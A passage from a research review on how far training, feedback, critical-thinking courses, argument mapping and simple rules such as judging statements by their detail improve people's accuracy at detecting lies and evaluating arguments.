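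A longer programme would be feasible for an insurer or a customs service. At about a minute per statement, 350 statements would take roughly six hours. The statements would have to come from many speakers in the setting where the judges work.

### Feedback in other kinds of judgment

Feedback doesn't always help in other fields either. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from experiments on many kinds of performance. Feedback improved performance by d = 0.41 on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. The results suggest that feedback works less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. Telling trainees that only a gifted few can catch liars could well do that.

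Cue-learning experiments are closer to lie detection. In each of many trials, people see the values of a few cues, predict an outcome and then learn what it was. Karelaia and Hogarth examined 163 sets of results from before and after practice, which lasted 103 trials on average. Achievement rose by .18, or 44% of its starting level. After controlling for starting achievement and differences between the tasks, they found no evidence that outcome feedback caused the improvement. Telling people how the cues were related to the outcome did help.

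These tasks should have been much easier to learn than lie detection, because their cues had an average correlation of .82 with the outcome. Earlier research that Karelaia and Hogarth review found that outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues reported in 1973 that it can even prevent people from learning under uncertainty, possibly because even a good rule is often wrong when cues are weak. The best available formula for detecting lies is 68% accurate, so a judge who followed it would be wrong about one statement in three and might abandon it after a few bad results.

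Some findings are more hopeful for lie detection. People improved more when they had to work out the cues for themselves than when the experimenter supplied them. Practice also seemed to help more when cues overlapped, so that one could stand in for another. Both conditions probably apply to speech, where vividness and detail often occur together. But these comparisons are between different studies, and the groups didn't start at the same level.

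Explanatory feedback tells a judge which features should have led to the correct answer. In 1989, William Balzer and two colleagues reviewed research on feedback that goes beyond whether an answer was right. According to *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, the review distinguished information about how cues relate to the outcome, how the judge uses them, and how well the two agree. In an experiment by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, the necessary part was the information about how cues relate to the outcome, according to *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues. Showing judges how they use cues isn't enough if they don't know how they should use them instead.

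Explanation can help even when the outcome is perfectly predictable. Adelman (1981) compared explanatory and outcome feedback in tasks that varied in how much the subject matter helped people guess how the cues worked. When the subject matter gave no help, people did better with explanatory feedback, even though the right rule would have predicted every outcome. People can therefore struggle to learn from outcomes because they haven't thought of the right rule, and not only because of random error.

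*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, however, reports that no type of additional feedback improved performance, and every type except the percentage correct made it worse. Its 972 participants each completed 300 trials with cues and outcomes that could take only two values. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In its three experiments with tasks of this kind, additional feedback could help if it allowed people to work out whether each cue was positively or negatively related to the outcome.

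If that is right, explanatory feedback may have fewer errors to correct in lie detection, because people seldom mistake a sign of lying for a sign of honesty, or the reverse, when they make actual judgments. It would be more useful for an unfamiliar sign whose meaning they couldn't guess. The explanations would also have many exceptions, because honest speakers sometimes give few details too.

### Learning on the job

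The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experience produces trustworthy intuition only when the environment contains regular cues and people have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People who judge strangers' honesty for a living often have long practice but lack both regular cues and that kind of feedback.

Long experience did not guarantee better judgment in cue-based tasks either. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices but did not choose better cues or judge more accurately overall. Prompt scoring may not be enough on its own to improve judgment, since forecasters who had already received scores for a season did not do significantly better than newcomers.

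At work, the feedback can also be one-sided. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 travellers are smuggling something, and a customs officer searches the 50 who look most suspicious and catches two smugglers. The officer learns about the two catches and the 48 needless searches, but not about the 18 smugglers who walked past. The officer did better than chance, since 4% of the suspicious-looking travellers were smuggling, compared with about 2% of the rest, but has no way to find this out. If the service also searched some travellers at random, it could tell officers how often they were wrong about travellers they would have let through.

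*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* speculates that ordinary life may provide more useful feedback than this. People sometimes discover lies later, from evidence or from someone else, and years of such discoveries could explain why their intuitions match the real cues so well. If so, adults start a training course having already learned most of what outcomes can teach them about how liars behave, and another 20 scored statements will add little.

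## Whether critical-thinking instruction improves the evaluation of arguments

Courses in critical thinking raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, which is almost the same as the gain from lie-detection training. This similarity might be surprising, because a teacher can point to the faulty step in an argument but seldom to anything that gives away a lie. Some intensive courses may do better, but they take a lot of time, and researchers have rarely assigned students to them at random.

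Educators use the term "critical thinking" for interpreting information, drawing inferences and explaining one's own reasons, as well as for judging other people's arguments. Many standard tests mix these skills together, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that someone has become better at judging arguments.

### What the meta-analyses found

The largest collection of evidence comes from Philip Abrami and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal. In 2008 they combined 161 results from 117 studies, with 20,698 participants, and found an average effect of 0.34. By 2015 they had 867 results but kept only 341, mainly because many of the others came from studies without a comparison group or with home-made tests. The average effect of these 341 was g = 0.30. If that is right, the average student who takes a course scores higher than about 62% of those who don't.

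The comparison groups usually received ordinary teaching, so the average gain of 0.30 is on top of whatever ordinary teaching achieves. Results varied widely, and in almost a quarter of the 341 comparisons, the students who had taken the course did worse than the comparison group.

*Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), from Clearing House Unterricht, a Munich service that reviews research for teachers, breaks down the 2015 results by course type and teaching method.

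| Course or method | Average effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| General principles, without a particular subject | 0.26 | 44 |
| A subject, with the principles of critical thinking made explicit | 0.29 | 152 |
| A subject, with the principles left implicit | 0.23 | 61 |
| General principles taught alongside a subject | 0.38 | 84 |
| Discussion | 0.23 | 43 |
| Realistic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
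| Discussion and realistic problems | 0.32 | 45 |
| Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

In 2008, Abrami and colleagues concluded that teaching general principles alongside a subject clearly worked best and that leaving the principles implicit worked worst. In 2015, with twice as many results, they found the same order, but the differences were no longer statistically reliable. In the 2008 analysis, they also found larger gains where teachers had received special training, and the smallest gains where a course only listed critical thinking among its aims.

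The 0.57 for the three methods combined is the most interesting figure in the table. Mentoring here means that someone more expert works one-to-one with a student, demonstrating good reasoning and correcting mistakes, so it resembles explanatory feedback. In one such study, veterinary students on a distance-learning course discussed cases online. Those whose instructor guided and questioned them scored 0.53 higher than those who held unguided discussions.

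The evidence for mentoring is weak, though. Only 19 results combined mentoring with discussion and realistic problems, and their advantage over those two methods without mentoring was barely statistically significant. Mentoring considered separately made no reliable difference.

Longer courses did not do better. The average effect was 0.66 for courses of up to two days and 0.23 for courses of more than a semester, although there were only 13 results for the short courses and the differences between lengths were not reliable. Researchers may test a short course immediately and on exactly what it taught, which would make its effect look larger. The average also varied with the kind of test. It was 0.57 for tests of critical thinking about the course's subject, but fell to 0.40 when Abrami and colleagues counted only the standardised ones.

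### Why a rise in scores isn't the effect of a course

Many researchers test students before and after a course without a comparison group, so any rise in scores includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that older people may think more critically than younger ones, or that people may learn to do so from life whether or not they attend college. Students may also do better on the second test because they have seen it before. The average score also rises if the weakest students drop out, even when no one has improved.

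The 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much study design matters. Before they discarded the weaker studies, the average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomized experiments.

A comparison group doesn't help much if it differs from the taught group at the start, as in *Enhancing critical thinking skills and self-directed learning among critical care nursing students* (2026).

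| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught students | 96.2 | 101.9 | +5.7 |
| Other students | 101.6 | 99.4 | −2.2 |

The published effect size of 0.67 measures only how much the taught students changed. The effect is about 0.3 if we compare the two groups' final scores, and about 0.9 if we compare their changes. We can't tell from the scores which figure is closest to the truth, because the taught students started more than five points behind. If that gap was partly due to chance, their scores would have risen and the other group's would have fallen even without teaching.

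The same problem affects estimates of what students gain from college as a whole. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel combined 71 research reports spanning 48 years. They estimated that a student who arrives at the 50th percentile leaves four years later at the 72nd, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* of the paper. That is a rise of about 0.58 standard deviations. But people of the same age who work instead of attending college might also improve, and a comparison among college students can't measure by how much.

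Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) describes an OECD study that used the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+), a test of critical thinking, problem solving and writing. In that study, 58% of students entering higher education scored in the two lowest levels of critical thinking, compared with 47% of those about to leave. Even if college produced the whole difference, nearly half the students were finishing at those levels.

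Huber and Kuncel also found that programmes with a special emphasis on critical thinking did not produce larger long-run gains than an ordinary college education. Nursing programmes, for example, treat critical thinking as a skill every student must develop, but nursing students improved no more than other students.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.30 in Abrami's meta-analysis. Students who take a dedicated course may get ahead for a time, until the others catch up. A programme's documents can also list critical thinking as a goal when its courses do little to teach it, and Abrami and colleagues found the smallest gains in such cases. Students also don't choose nursing at random, so the comparison with other students is only rough. Still, someone planning a long course for judges has reason to worry that a promising gain at the end of the first semester may not last until the end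 of the fourth year.

Newer results favour explicit teaching but don't remove these doubts. The Council for Aid for Education (2026) compared three groups of business master's students at an American university, who received no, implicit or explicit instruction in critical thinking. The group that received explicit instruction scored highest on the CLA+. The council produces that test, so it has an interest in showing that courses can raise scores on it. And unless students were randomly assigned, the groups may have differed to begin with.

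### How argument mapping works

Some teachers make much stronger claims for argument mapping than for critical-thinking courses in general. An argument map is usually a diagram in which boxes contain statements and arrows show how one statement bears on another (*Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, 2015). Advocates hope that people can follow complicated reasoning more easily when they can see its structure.

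The official in the earlier example reasons that speed cameras made the roads safer because accidents fell in the year after the city installed them. A student could map this argument in four steps.

1. Put the conclusion at the top: *the cameras made the roads safer*.
2. Write the stated reason underneath, with the label "because": *accidents fell in the year after the city installed the cameras*.
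3. Ask what else must be true for that reason to support the conclusion. The official is assuming that *accidents would not have fallen as much without the cameras*. This hidden premise goes beside the stated reason, in a box with a dashed border.
4. Write any objection under the statement it attacks, with the label "however": *accidents had been falling just as quickly for five years before that*.

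The map shows that the objection is to the hidden premise, not the stated reason. The official's accident figures may be correct, and checking them again would be a waste of time. The stated reason and the hidden premise belong together because neither supports the conclusion without the other. If the official added that drivers now slow down near the cameras, the student would draw this as a separate reason, since it could still support the conclusion if the first reason failed.

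### The Princeton seminar

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study to measure the effect of argument mapping with a demanding reasoning test. Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton University, in seven seminars of fifteen. Every week for twelve weeks, the students worked in twos and threes to map arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, and they mapped further texts as homework. The instructors commented on each student's draft maps, let the student revise them, and then gave detailed comments on the finished work. They rarely explained the readings.

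*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* describes a schedule of at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours in all. For the first four weeks, students filled in partly completed maps, with less help each time, and then drew their own from scratch.

The comparison group was 56 other first-year Princeton students. The researchers focused on recruiting students who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place. Both groups answered a set of logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, at the start of the semester and a different but equivalent set 85 days later.

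The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time than the first, and the other students answered 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues express the difference of about 2.1 questions as an effect size of 0.71, which makes the seminar sound more than twice as effective as the average critical-thinking course.

But most of that advantage depends on how they calculated it. The 0.71 comes from dividing by the standard deviation of students' *changes* in score, which was about 2.9 questions. Meta-analyses normally divide by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which was 4.1 questions and gives an effect of about 0.52. The seminar students also started 1.5 questions behind. In these data, students who started one question lower tended to gain 0.4 of a question more, so the lower start could account for about 0.6 of the seminar's 2.1-question advantage. Cullen and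 colleagues' own analysis adjusts for this and puts the advantage at 1.5 questions, which is an effect of 0.37 when divided by 4.1.

An LSAT logical-reasoning section has about 25 questions, so an advantage of 1.5 questions is about six percentage points. This is a real improvement on a difficult test, among students who were already good at such tests, but it took them roughly 120 hours.

The researchers also had a grader compare essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory philosophy course, without knowing who had written which. The seminar students' essays were better organised, presented the arguments more accurately, and scored higher overall (d = 0.87). Writing an essay is closer to what a judge has to do than answering multiple-choice questions. But 15 essays is a small sample, and students who choose a demanding seminar on arguments may already write better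 essays about them.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the maps themselves contributed. The comparison students took the usual Princeton courses but had no intensive training in analysing arguments. Perhaps students who spent 120 hours analysing the same texts in ordinary prose, with the same individual comments, would have improved as much.

### Earlier evidence for mapping

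In *Argumentation.io*, which introduces a teaching app, Surovell (2023) says that argument mapping is about twice as effective as other ways of improving students' critical thinking. The evidence for claims of this size is weaker than the Princeton study's.

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, describe studies of university students and intelligence analysts who took tests before and after intensive practice with mapping software. Some studies had a comparison group. Others compared the participants' improvement with averages from meta-analyses, which covered different students on different courses, often at different universities. If mapping classes attract keener students or better teachers, their students will improve more than those averages even if the mapping has no effect.

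Another problem is that most of the earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Its two forms are not equivalent and share some identical or barely altered questions, so a student can improve partly by remembering them. Cullen and colleagues point to later research in which mapping students took both the California test and a set of LSAT questions. The effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. A gain of 0.7 on the California test might therefore correspond to only a little over 0.2 on the harder LSAT questions.

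One of the Princeton researchers, van der Brugge, is even more sceptical about the tests in general. In the doctoral thesis *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018), van der Brugge concludes that most tests made specifically for critical thinking fail to meet the usual standards of measurement. Where a test is reliable, it may be measuring little more than intelligence or careful reading. This matters less for training judges than for the theory of critical thinking, because a judge who learns to read arguments more carefully has learned something useful, whether or not that counts as critical thinking.

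Diagrams seem to help in other settings too. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) found that students in a first-year writing course wrote better arguments after learning to diagram them, even after controlling for several other differences between students. But this is evidence about writing arguments, which isn't the same as recognizing when someone else's argument is bad.

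### Teaching people to notice an irrelevant reason

Some researchers have studied argument evaluation much more directly, by giving people a single sentence containing a claim and a reason and asking only whether the reason supports the claim.

Untrained students find evaluating arguments surprisingly hard. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, gave students arguments about smacking children and about violence on television. One of the flawed arguments was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. The reason is irrelevant to the claim, and seeing this takes no special knowledge.

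In the first experiment, with 40 students, average discrimination (d′) was 0.82 for arguments that television does not cause violence and 0.45 for arguments that it does. At these levels, a judge with no bias towards "acceptable" or "flawed" would be right about 66% and 59% of the time, respectively. Untrained people judge these arguments better than they detect lies, where d′ averages 0.24, but not by as much as one would hope.

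Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) tested a tutorial that explained the parts of an argument and told students to pay attention to exactly what the claim says. The tutorial improved students' evaluation of arguments overall, but they learned to judge the connection between the claim and the reason only if they also received immediate feedback while practising. A web version also helped high-school students.

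Feedback therefore seems to help people judge arguments more than it helps them judge lies. A student who is told that an argument about television is flawed can reread it and find the fault, but someone who replays a recording of a lie may find nothing that gave it away.

There is also some evidence from ordinary classrooms. In a 1994 experiment in Israel, Zohar, Weinberger and Tamir taught seventh-grade biology students to recognise fallacies, find unstated assumptions and separate a study's results from the conclusions people draw from them. Among the nearly 500 students with reported scores, those who took the programme improved much more on a test of critical thinking in biology than those who didn't, and also did better on a general test.

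### The pull of a conclusion people like

The main objection is that people may not use what they have learned. They may judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and look for faults only when they don't.

Psychologists call one form of this belief bias. For example, someone might argue, "All birds have lungs; sparrows have lungs; so sparrows are birds." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since bats also have lungs. *Neural Correlates of Belief-Bias Reasoning as Predictors of Critical Thinking* explains that researchers measure the bias by comparing arguments where logic and belief agree with arguments like this one, where they conflict. Belief helps people judge an argument when it agrees with logic and misleads them when it doesn't.

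Wolfe and Kurby studied the same problem in students chosen for their known views on smacking and television violence. They measured discrimination, the ability to tell good reasons from irrelevant ones, separately from response bias, the tendency to answer "acceptable" whether or not the reason is good. Students' beliefs made no detectable difference to discrimination, but students were readier to answer "acceptable", for good and bad arguments alike, when they agreed with the claim.

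A second experiment with 118 students gave much the same result. The more strongly students believed in smacking, the more readily they accepted arguments for it (a correlation of .42) and the less readily they accepted arguments against it (.24). The pattern for television violence was weaker. Students with no strong opinion were no better at spotting bad reasons than anyone else.

Strong opinions bias a judge by shifting the cut-off for accepting an argument, but they leave the underlying skill intact. This is more encouraging than if they stopped people from thinking. Unlike general suspicion, this bias doesn't cancel out when a judge has to choose between two opposing speakers, because it favors only one of them.

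Suppose a judge with a d′ of 0.64, about the average for the television arguments, compares a sound argument with a flawed argument for the opposite conclusion. By the formula for two-speaker choices, a judge with no preference between the conclusions will pick the sound argument 67% of the time. If liking a conclusion makes the argument for it seem half a standard deviation better, the judge will be right 79% of the time when the sound argument supports the conclusion they like, but only 54% of the time when the flawed one does. Average accuracy hardly changes, so a test that reported only the average would not reveal the bias.

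#### Whether instruction reduces it

Evidence is mixed on whether people who are better at judging arguments are also less biased. Wolfe and Kurby tested for this link eight times across their first two experiments and found it once. They also describe earlier work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which students whose ratings of arguments agreed more with experts' ratings relied less on their own beliefs. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes research in which scientists, including advanced doctoral students, judged arguments by their quality and internal consistency rather than by their own opinions. Scientific training might have taught them to do this, but people who already think this way may also be more likely to become scientists.

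Intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people weigh arguments fairly. In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) reports experiments in which people wrote down their thoughts on disputed public issues. More intelligent people were, if anything, slightly more biased towards their own side, perhaps because they were better at thinking of reasons for what they already believed.

Perkins also tried to teach people to consider the other side. At three American high schools, 37 students took a course of sixteen lessons, each about an hour long. They learned to ask whether each reason was true and relevant and whether they had left any out, and they practised finding reasons against their own position. They wrote about public issues before and after the course, and the scorers didn't know which answers were written before it and which after. The students paid much more attention to the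 other side in the later answers.

The course had no untaught comparison group, but growing older is unlikely to explain the students' improvement. In earlier research by the same team, students added only about a tenth of a line of argument for each year of education. A better reason for caution is that the students had just spent four weeks with teachers who kept asking for reasons on the other side, so they knew what a good answer should look like. They might not think of opposing reasons when nobody was marking their work.

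Even then, someone can list three reasons against their own view and judge all three too harshly. Perkins measured what people wrote. Wolfe and Kurby measured what people accepted, which is closer to a judge's job. *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, by Wolfe and Britt, suggests that people's writing is one-sided partly because of what they think the task requires. Participants used more information from the other side in their essays when the instructions told them to research both sides.

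Training in formal logic has a similar limitation. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, people taught the rules of deduction became more accurate when asked whether an argument was logically valid. But when they were asked whether its conclusion was believable, the argument's logic influenced their answers hardly more than before. The training didn't lead them to consider validity unprompted. A judge with this training would still need clear instructions to assess whether the argument works rather than whether its conclusion sounds right.

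### How the gains compare with those for lie detection

| | Lie-detection training | Critical-thinking instruction | Princeton mapping seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37, after adjustment |
| Approximate gain in percentage points | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Usual length | Up to three hours | A semester or more | About 120 hours |
| Evidence | 30 studies | 341 results | One study |

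The percentage for critical-thinking instruction is only a rough guide, because it is calculated for an LSAT-style test on the assumption that scores vary as much as they did at Princeton. But in every row, there is little sign that people gained much more from being taught to judge arguments than from being taught to detect lies, even though they usually spent far longer learning.

There is more evidence of improvement for critical thinking than for lie detection, with ten times as many results, but it isn't cleaner. Only about 15% of the results that Abrami and colleagues first sorted by design came from true experiments, and the tests often measured several skills at once. Lie-detection tests have a clearer outcome, because every statement is either a lie or the truth. Applying better reasoning to unfamiliar subjects is a separate problem, and *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026) concludes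 that it takes deliberate practice.

There are still good reasons to think that judging arguments is more teachable than detecting lies. One is that people differ in how skilled they are at judging arguments. If the Princeton students had differed only by luck, their scores on a 25-question test would have had a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 questions. The actual figure was 4.1, so about two thirds of the variation reflected lasting differences between students, even at a university that selects for this kind of ability. Lie-detection scores vary little more than they would by luck. Since some people are good at judging arguments, a teacher can find out what they do and try to teach it to others. Irving and Askell's plan to select good judges also makes more sense for arguments than it would for lies.

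People can also become more accurate at evaluating arguments than at detecting lies. Even the best formulas for detecting lies are wrong about nearly a third of all statements, but a reader can judge every one of the television arguments correctly by checking whether the reason bears on the claim, because the fault is in the text. Students can also tell when an explanation makes sense, so one good example may teach them more than hundreds of scored recordings could.

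The benefit of this training depends on the fault being visible in the argument. Wolfe and Kurby used only reasons that were acceptable or accurate in themselves, and told students to judge only whether the reason supported the claim. One of their sound arguments was that smacking works because methodologically sound studies have shown that it reduces aggression. A student trained to check the connection between reason and claim should accept this argument, since such studies would support the claim, but can't tell from the sentence whether they exist.

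## Simple rules and better questions as alternatives to training

Courses in lie detection and critical thinking raise accuracy by roughly four or five percentage points on average. Some researchers have instead given judges a single rule and had them ignore everything else, or questioned speakers in ways that make lies easier to recognise. Both approaches have produced larger gains than the average course, though mostly with statements that suited the method.

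### Judging by detail alone

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Verschuere, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge statements only by how detailed they were. Most training instead gives people more cues to consider. One set of scales for judging reports has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn, and a $900 million American programme trained airport staff to screen passengers using 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues chose detail because it is the best-supported cue. People who lived through an event can usually describe it more fully than people who invented it, and liars have reason to avoid details that someone could check.

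Most of the statements were alibis. Some students stole an exam paper as part of the experiment, while others spent the same time innocently on campus. Afterwards they all claimed to be innocent, so the liars had to describe things they hadn't done.

In the first four studies, some people rated how truthful each statement was, using any cues they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or only how easily someone could verify it from, say, a security camera or a card payment. In Studies 2 and 3, a total of 338 judges used a scale from −100 to 100. Those who rated truthfulness gave true statements an average of 27 and lies 25, so they could hardly tell them apart. For those who rated detail, the averages were 37 and 15. Study 4 found the same pattern with transcripts of German speakers.

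These results don't yet show that people can detect lies, because the participants who rated detail never had to say whether anyone was lying. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2023), one referee objected that the two groups had answered different questions. Verschuere and colleagues responded by adding Studies 8 and 9, in which everyone judged whether each statement was true.

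| Study | Judges | Correct using detail alone | Correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (pooled ratings) | 338 | 65% and 67% | 50% and 52%, using any cues |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | 79% | No comparison group |
| 8 | 99 | 58.9% | 54.3%, using four cues |
| 9 | 382 | 66.4% | 59.1%, using four cues |

For Studies 2 and 3, the researchers averaged the ratings that roughly ten to sixteen people gave each statement, then found the cut-off that best separated lies from truths in one study and applied it to the other. A single judge would have done less well than these averages. But the pooled ratings of detail separated truths from lies by about d = 0.8, almost the same as the 0.77 that trained coders achieved by counting the details in the same statements, so people apparently don't need training to recognise a detailed account.

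Study 6 had the best result. Four interviewers asked 44 people to describe the previous half hour and encouraged them to keep talking for ten minutes. Each interviewer then rated the account's detail from 0 to 10 and called it true if it scored six or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.24 for typical untrained judges. However, according to the supplement by Verschuere and colleagues, the interviewers had some training: they had read the relevant research and practised coding details in a workshop. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of their success came from the rule, the workshop or the long interviews.

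In Studies 8 and 9, people read transcripts of those interviews and decided whether each statement was true. Before deciding, one group rated only detail, while the other rated detail and three further cues. The group that rated only detail did better in both studies, by 4.7 and 7.3 points.

In Study 9, the judges who used four cues gave the truths an average of 6.5 for detail and the lies 4.7, while the judges who rated only detail gave them 6.4 and 4.4. Both groups noticed nearly the same difference, but the judges with four cues relied on it less in their decisions.

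### Why ignoring information can help

A useless cue makes judgments less accurate if the judge gives it any weight. Suppose truths and lies differ in detail by 0.9 standard deviations (d = 0.9), and a judge adds up four scores, one for detail and three for useless cues. The useless cues leave the average difference between truths and lies at 0.9 but add random variation. If the four scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, so the difference shrinks to 0.9/2 = 0.45 standard deviations.

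With the best cut-off and equal numbers of lies and truths, the judge's accuracy is

proportion correct = Φ(d/2)

where Φ again turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Accuracy falls from 67% with detail alone to 59% with all four cues.

A judge who knew the cues were useless could ignore them without losing accuracy. But learning how useful each cue is can take hundreds of scored statements, and using only the best cue avoids this problem.

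Extra cues can also help. If detail has strength D and three extra cues have an average strength of x, the equal-weight sum of all four has strength (D + 3x)/2, which is greater than D when x is more than a third of D.

This explanation doesn't fit Study 9 well. Trained coders found that truths and lies in these interviews differed by 1.09 in verifiable details, so the three extra cues would have to average more than about 0.36 to be worth adding. In Study 8 they averaged 0.28, partly because admitting a lapse of memory was equally common in truths and lies. In Study 9 the researchers replaced that cue with spontaneous corrections, which raised the average to 0.49. Judges using four cues should then have done better than judges using detail alone, but they fell further behind. This calculation is rough, because the cues may overlap and the judges in Study 9 read only the first 30% of each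 transcript. Still, it suggests that the judges using detail alone had some other advantage.

In Study 9, the researchers told the judges who relied on detail to call a statement true if they had rated its detail at six or more. The judges with four cues had to decide for themselves how to turn their ratings into a verdict, and nobody in Study 8 had a cut-off. Levine had pointed out that a judge who relies on detail must somehow decide how few details indicate a lie, and the researchers had made that decision for one group. Six was a good cut-off for these statements because it fell almost halfway between the average ratings of truths and lies.

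### What held up

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 new participants. They included groups that judged by detail with and without the cut-off, so the two explanations can be separated.

| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| Detail alone, with the cut-off | 67.0% |
| Four cues | 64.2% |
| Detail alone, without the cut-off | 62.4% |

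The result of Study 9 held up, but the effect was smaller. Judges who used detail with the cut-off still did better than judges who used four cues, but by 2.8 points instead of 7.3, with an effect size of 0.20 instead of 0.48. The result of Study 8 did not hold up. Without the cut-off, judges who used only detail did slightly worse than judges who used four cues.

Zickfeld and Elbæk count Study 9 as successfully replicated because the difference was again statistically significant, but their Bayes factor shows weaker evidence. It measures how much more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. For the original Study 9 it was 7,951, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but in the new data it was only 1.23, which is almost no evidence either way. For the comparison without the cut-off it was 0.06, so the data were about 17 times more likely if using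 one cue had no advantage.

The cut-off therefore seems to matter more than ignoring the other cues. Among judges who used only detail, those who had the cut-off did 4.6 points better. Judges with four cues might have benefited just as much from a rule for combining their ratings, such as calling a statement true if the average was above a certain number.

The judges with four cues also did well by ordinary standards, at 64%. The researchers had given them instructions too, telling them which cues to look for and what each one meant. But without a group that judged without instructions, we can't tell whether the instructions helped or the transcripts were easy.

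### When body language misleads

*Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison between judges who used the detail rule, with the cut-off at six, and judges who judged freely. Both groups had to decide whether each speaker was lying.

In the first experiment, 109 people saw twelve statements as text or video. Those with the rule were right 60.9% of the time and the others 52.6%. Seeing the speaker made no clear difference.

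The next two experiments tested whether body language could mislead people who were supposed to judge only detail. Students watched eight clips. In one set, the honest speakers looked away 80% of the time and the liars 29%, so anyone who thinks liars avoid eye contact would tend to misjudge them. In the other set, honest speakers and liars looked away equally often.

| Experiment and clips | Detail rule | Free judgment |
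|---|---|---|
| Second, ordinary eye contact | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| Second, misleading eye contact | 59.5% | 56.8% |
| Third, ordinary eye contact | 79.3% | about 58% |
| Third, misleading eye contact | 68.0% | 39.4% |

The rule lost nearly all its advantage over free judgment on the misleading clips in the second experiment, but kept a large advantage on the same clips in the third. Each group had only 20 to 25 people, so chance probably explains some of the difference between the two results. When the two experiments are combined, accuracy on the misleading clips is about 64% with the rule and 48% with free judgment.

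Lob and colleagues conclude that misleading eye contact can still affect people who follow the rule. Judges obeyed the cut-off more than 90% of the time, so eye contact would have to work by making honest speakers seem less detailed when they looked away. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that honest speakers and liars differed less in detail in the misleading clips. The honest speakers used 2.6 times as many words as the liars in the ordinary clips, but only 1.5 times as many in the misleading ones. The original interviewers had also seen a smaller difference in detail between the speakers in the misleading clips. The rule should therefore have worked less well on these clips even if the judges had never seen the speakers' faces. With only four liars and four honest speakers in each set, it is hard to separate the effect of eye contact from that of detail.

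A simple rule is useful only if it relies on a good cue. The third experiment also included a group that judged by eye contact alone, with a similar cut-off. They were right 52% of the time on the ordinary clips and 19% on the misleading ones.

Detail is a much better cue for alibis than for most other statements. Lob and colleagues cite an average difference in detail between true and false statements of d = 0.94 in alibi studies, compared with 0.30 in the general literature. With the best cut-off, a difference of 0.94 would let a judge reach about 68% accuracy, close to what people achieved in Study 9, while a difference of 0.30 would allow only 56%. Verschuere and colleagues accept that the rule applies to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to give details, not to opinions or feelings. The cue must also be easy to recognise. People can rate detail without practice,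 but people who took a short course on complications missed most of them.

### Questions that make lies easier to spot

The detail rule worked partly because the interviewers had pressed people to keep talking. Other researchers have designed questions that honest people can answer more easily than liars can.

Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested this approach at international airports. Their method is called Controlled Cognitive Engagement, and a presentation by Ormerod and Dando describes three stages:

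1. The agent chats with the passenger to put them at ease and see how they normally behave.
2. The agent asks open questions that the passenger can't predict, so that the passenger commits to an account.
3. The agent tests the account with a question that the passenger should be able to answer if it is true.

For example, an agent might ask someone who claims to work in a particular town how they get to the office. The agent can repeat the stages with new topics and decides after three rounds. Dando (2014) explains that liars can't stick to a prepared script when the questions are unpredictable. Agents using this method spoke almost 75% less than those looking for suspicious signs, which left them more time to listen.

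The trial involved 162 security agents at seven major European airports, according to Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of them to a week of classroom instruction and a week of on-the-job training. The other 83 continued to look for suspicious signs, such as fidgeting and avoiding eye contact. Over eight months, 204 mock passengers with false identities mixed with ordinary travellers and tried to get past the agents. Interviews lasted about three minutes with either method.

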